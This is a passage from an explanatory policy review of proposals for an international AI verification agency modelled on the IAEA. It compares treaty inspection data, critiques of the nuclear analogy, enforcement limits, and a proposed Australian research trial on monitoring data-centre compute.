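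### Which tools could come first

Krawec examined 24 IAEA verification tools without taking a position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. For each tool, Krawec looked for equivalents for AI models and for computing hardware, then asked how complex each would be, whether one organisation or country could adopt it alone, who would want it, and whether it could be ready within a year.

A public version of the IAEA's open-source database scored highest, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting got a medium rating. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Krawec suggests they could add incident reports and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. Companies might agree to this to avoid stricter laws, but they would choose what to leave out, so inspectors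 would need other evidence to check the reports against.

Krawec gives compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware a low rating, even though chips are easier to count than plutonium, because no organisation has the power to demand them. The ratings therefore mostly reflect what people can do now, rather than how useful each tool would be under an agreement. Once states had given an inspectorate that power, it would probably ask for hardware inventories early on.

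This affects the choice between the four options. Researchers and national bodies can build the database and encourage voluntary reporting now, while international hardware inventories have to wait for a treaty. Krawec also suggests a verification research programme inside an existing organisation, such as the Global Partnership on AI at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The programme could develop common standards for measuring computation before anyone has the right to inspect it.

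### What past treaties suggest

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University looked for patterns in a database of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Treaties between two countries relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time and used inspectors from an international institution 4.9 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 per cent of the time.

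They conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate. Dozens of countries cannot easily organise inspections of each other, and a neutral organisation's findings are harder to dismiss as political. These are good reasons, but the tenfold difference overstates how strongly the numbers support them. Even among treaties with many members, more than half the cases did not use institutional inspectors. For an agreement only between the United States and China, the historical pattern suggests using American and Chinese inspectors.

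Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries inspecting each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose making continuous monitoring the main layer of an AI inspectorate, using data from power grids, chip exports, cloud services and voluntary company disclosures. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, and would visit other sites if the data looked suspicious or a member asked. The proposal models the monitoring layer on the 337-facility network that monitors for nuclear tests.

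Another possible reason for the difference is that an international inspectorate working at the same civilian plants for decades has more reason to install cameras than a country making occasional visits to a rival's missile bases. Remote monitoring may also replace fewer visits than its popularity suggests. The IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010, roughly a year's fieldwork for seven inspectors.

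They also propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. Under existing treaties, a member usually has to accuse another member first, and in practice nobody does so if the suspect has a powerful ally. An automatic trigger would avoid this problem, but it would have to be very accurate. Suppose there were 1,325 sites, each with one false alarm a year, and two inspectors spent three days on each alarm. False alarms would then take up 7,950 field days a year, enough to occupy about 200 people. The inspectorate would do better to ask the operator for an explanation first and visit only if the answer was unsatisfactory.

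Andersson Sundén and colleagues oppose giving the work to the IAEA. They would model a new organisation on the OPCW, particularly its cooperation with industry, and expect the new body to revise its inspection rules continuously. Chemical inspectors can still largely use rules from 1997 because chemical weapons have changed little. AI inspectors would also have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, while chemical inspectors can often just test for a banned substance. Both are reasons for creating a new body if the rules cover what AI models can do. For a simple cap on chips, the IAEA's existing procedures would need much less revision, and the stronger objection to using the agency is its lack of money and staff.

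### Is the nuclear comparison a mistake?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison altogether in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, in which a few countries control materials that others need and cannot get elsewhere. In their view, AI has no such material. Smugglers have evaded controls on advanced chips, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

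They add that AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear technology has few uses of comparable importance outside weapons and power. Even an old, simple nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, but a slightly better AI model usually gives its owner only a slight advantage. They concede that a breakthrough to superintelligence might change this.

Their argument is strongest against using chip controls to keep AI away from most countries permanently. It is weaker against inspections in countries that already have the chips and have agreed to limit them. Such an agreement could work without an export cartel, but it would still need to account for new chips. Smuggling is another reason to keep a better register of chips.

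AI's value increases gradually, which makes an inspector's job harder. An agreement can set a limit anywhere on the scale, as a speed limit does, but people will keep arguing about where it should be. The predicted spread of chip production would also be a serious problem for the factory ledger. If ten countries made advanced AI chips, inspectors would have to watch many more plants, and countries would have more chances to build one in secret.

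Horowitz and Kahn prefer national and international standards organisations, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They argue that working on an IAEA for AI would take time away from more practical work. But standards often need inspectors too. The FDA, for example, sends them into drug factories. AI auditors could learn from those inspectors as well as from the IAEA, particularly about checking company records and software.

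Stewart (2023) argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that states accepted nuclear safeguards because they agreed on the danger, but that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. According to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Stewart also objects that AI is intangible, which makes it hard to safeguard like nuclear material, and that private companies dominate the field.

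Private ownership need not be a great obstacle, because companies also run many of the plants that IAEA inspectors visit. Inspectors could count chips, but there is good reason to doubt that they could keep track of finished models, because models are intangible.

Without an agreed account of how AI becomes dangerous, states have no obvious level at which to set a compute threshold. They could still agree on a provisional number for another reason, such as slowing a race between them. Inspectors could then enforce it, but they could not say how much danger a violation caused.

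### Supporters who expect less

Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, supports creating such an agency and thinks the comparison is better than many people believe. The agency would need access to data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts. Brundage expects computing supply chains to be much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML, compared with nine nuclear powers.

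That comparison is a little unfair, since it sets the suppliers of one technology against the owners of another. TSMC's position helps inspectors count new chips, but they would then have to follow millions of them to their buyers. Brundage calls a similar difficulty the "last mile" problem. Inspectors might easily track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but the top 100 would be much harder and the top 1,000 harder still. They might also miss that a company had switched off an important safety feature.

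Inspectors could also have little time to catch a violation. The 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, to give other countries time to respond. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could take hours, minutes or even seconds, although others may take months. Visits by human inspectors would be useless against the fastest changes. Brundage hopes AI auditors could help, but says nobody yet knows which risks this would work for. Weekly reports from monitoring equipment could still give enough warning of slower violations, such as a 29-day training run.

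*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) also values inspections but warns against expecting them to make countries obey. The IAEA investigates and reports but cannot punish anyone. In the 2000s, its findings on Iran led to sanctions and eventually to the 2015 deal, which the United States left in 2018. The OPCW, which inspects for chemical weapons, suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia blocked stronger measures at the UN Security Council.

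Recent events support this warning. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Ten weeks later, the agency still could not verify Iran's declared material and sites, except at Bushehr (Azernews, *Grossi*, 2026).

An AI inspectorate would face the same limit whoever ran it, so enforcement is not a strong reason to choose one of the four options over another. The limit is a reason to design inspections that produce clear evidence quickly, while other governments still have time to act. Wasil also thinks even a temporary agreement could be worth having, because it would give researchers time to make AI safer.

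Wasil would also copy the IAEA's emergency centre, which passes on information after a nuclear accident and helps countries ask for assistance. An AI version could collect reports of serious incidents and keep a list of people to call in each country. It wouldn't need inspectors or access to data centres, so governments could set it up much sooner than an inspectorate.

### A trial in Australia

The Lowy Institute's September 2026 article *AI needs trust* proposes bringing nuclear and AI expertise together in Australia first. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office already oversees the country's nuclear and chemical obligations and studies new verification methods with universities and national laboratories. Australia also hosts 21 stations in the network that monitors for nuclear tests. Its AI Safety Institute, announced in December 2025, has A$29.9 million over four years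 but no specific responsibility for verification.

Under the proposal, the two bodies would plan a joint research programme, open to universities, start-ups and data-centre operators. Researchers could install monitoring equipment in working data centres whose owners volunteered, and test whether patterns of power use reveal AI training. Australia has 160 data centres and another 90 in development, so operators could build the equipment into some of the new ones. The safeguards office would contribute its experience of verification but would not become an AI inspectorate.

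The Lowy Institute considers Australia a good host because it has no leading AI companies to protect and little use for a rival's secrets. The institute acknowledges that China would not see an American ally as neutral. This matters less for research than for inspections, because Chinese scientists could repeat a published experiment on their own equipment.

Australia's lack of leading AI companies is also a disadvantage, since few of its data centres are likely to run the kind of training that an agreement would limit. Researchers would have to run some themselves. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, renting 1,000 H100s for a week would cost about $336,000, which a national programme could afford. Researchers could then test sensors on many chips at once, which the existing power studies have not done, but their training run would still be far smaller than a leading company's.

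The safeguards office could be most useful in realistic exercises. A data-centre operator could hide a training run among ordinary work, and a team of nuclear inspectors and AI engineers would have a few days to find it. Repeating the exercise with only inspectors or only engineers would show how much each group contributed.
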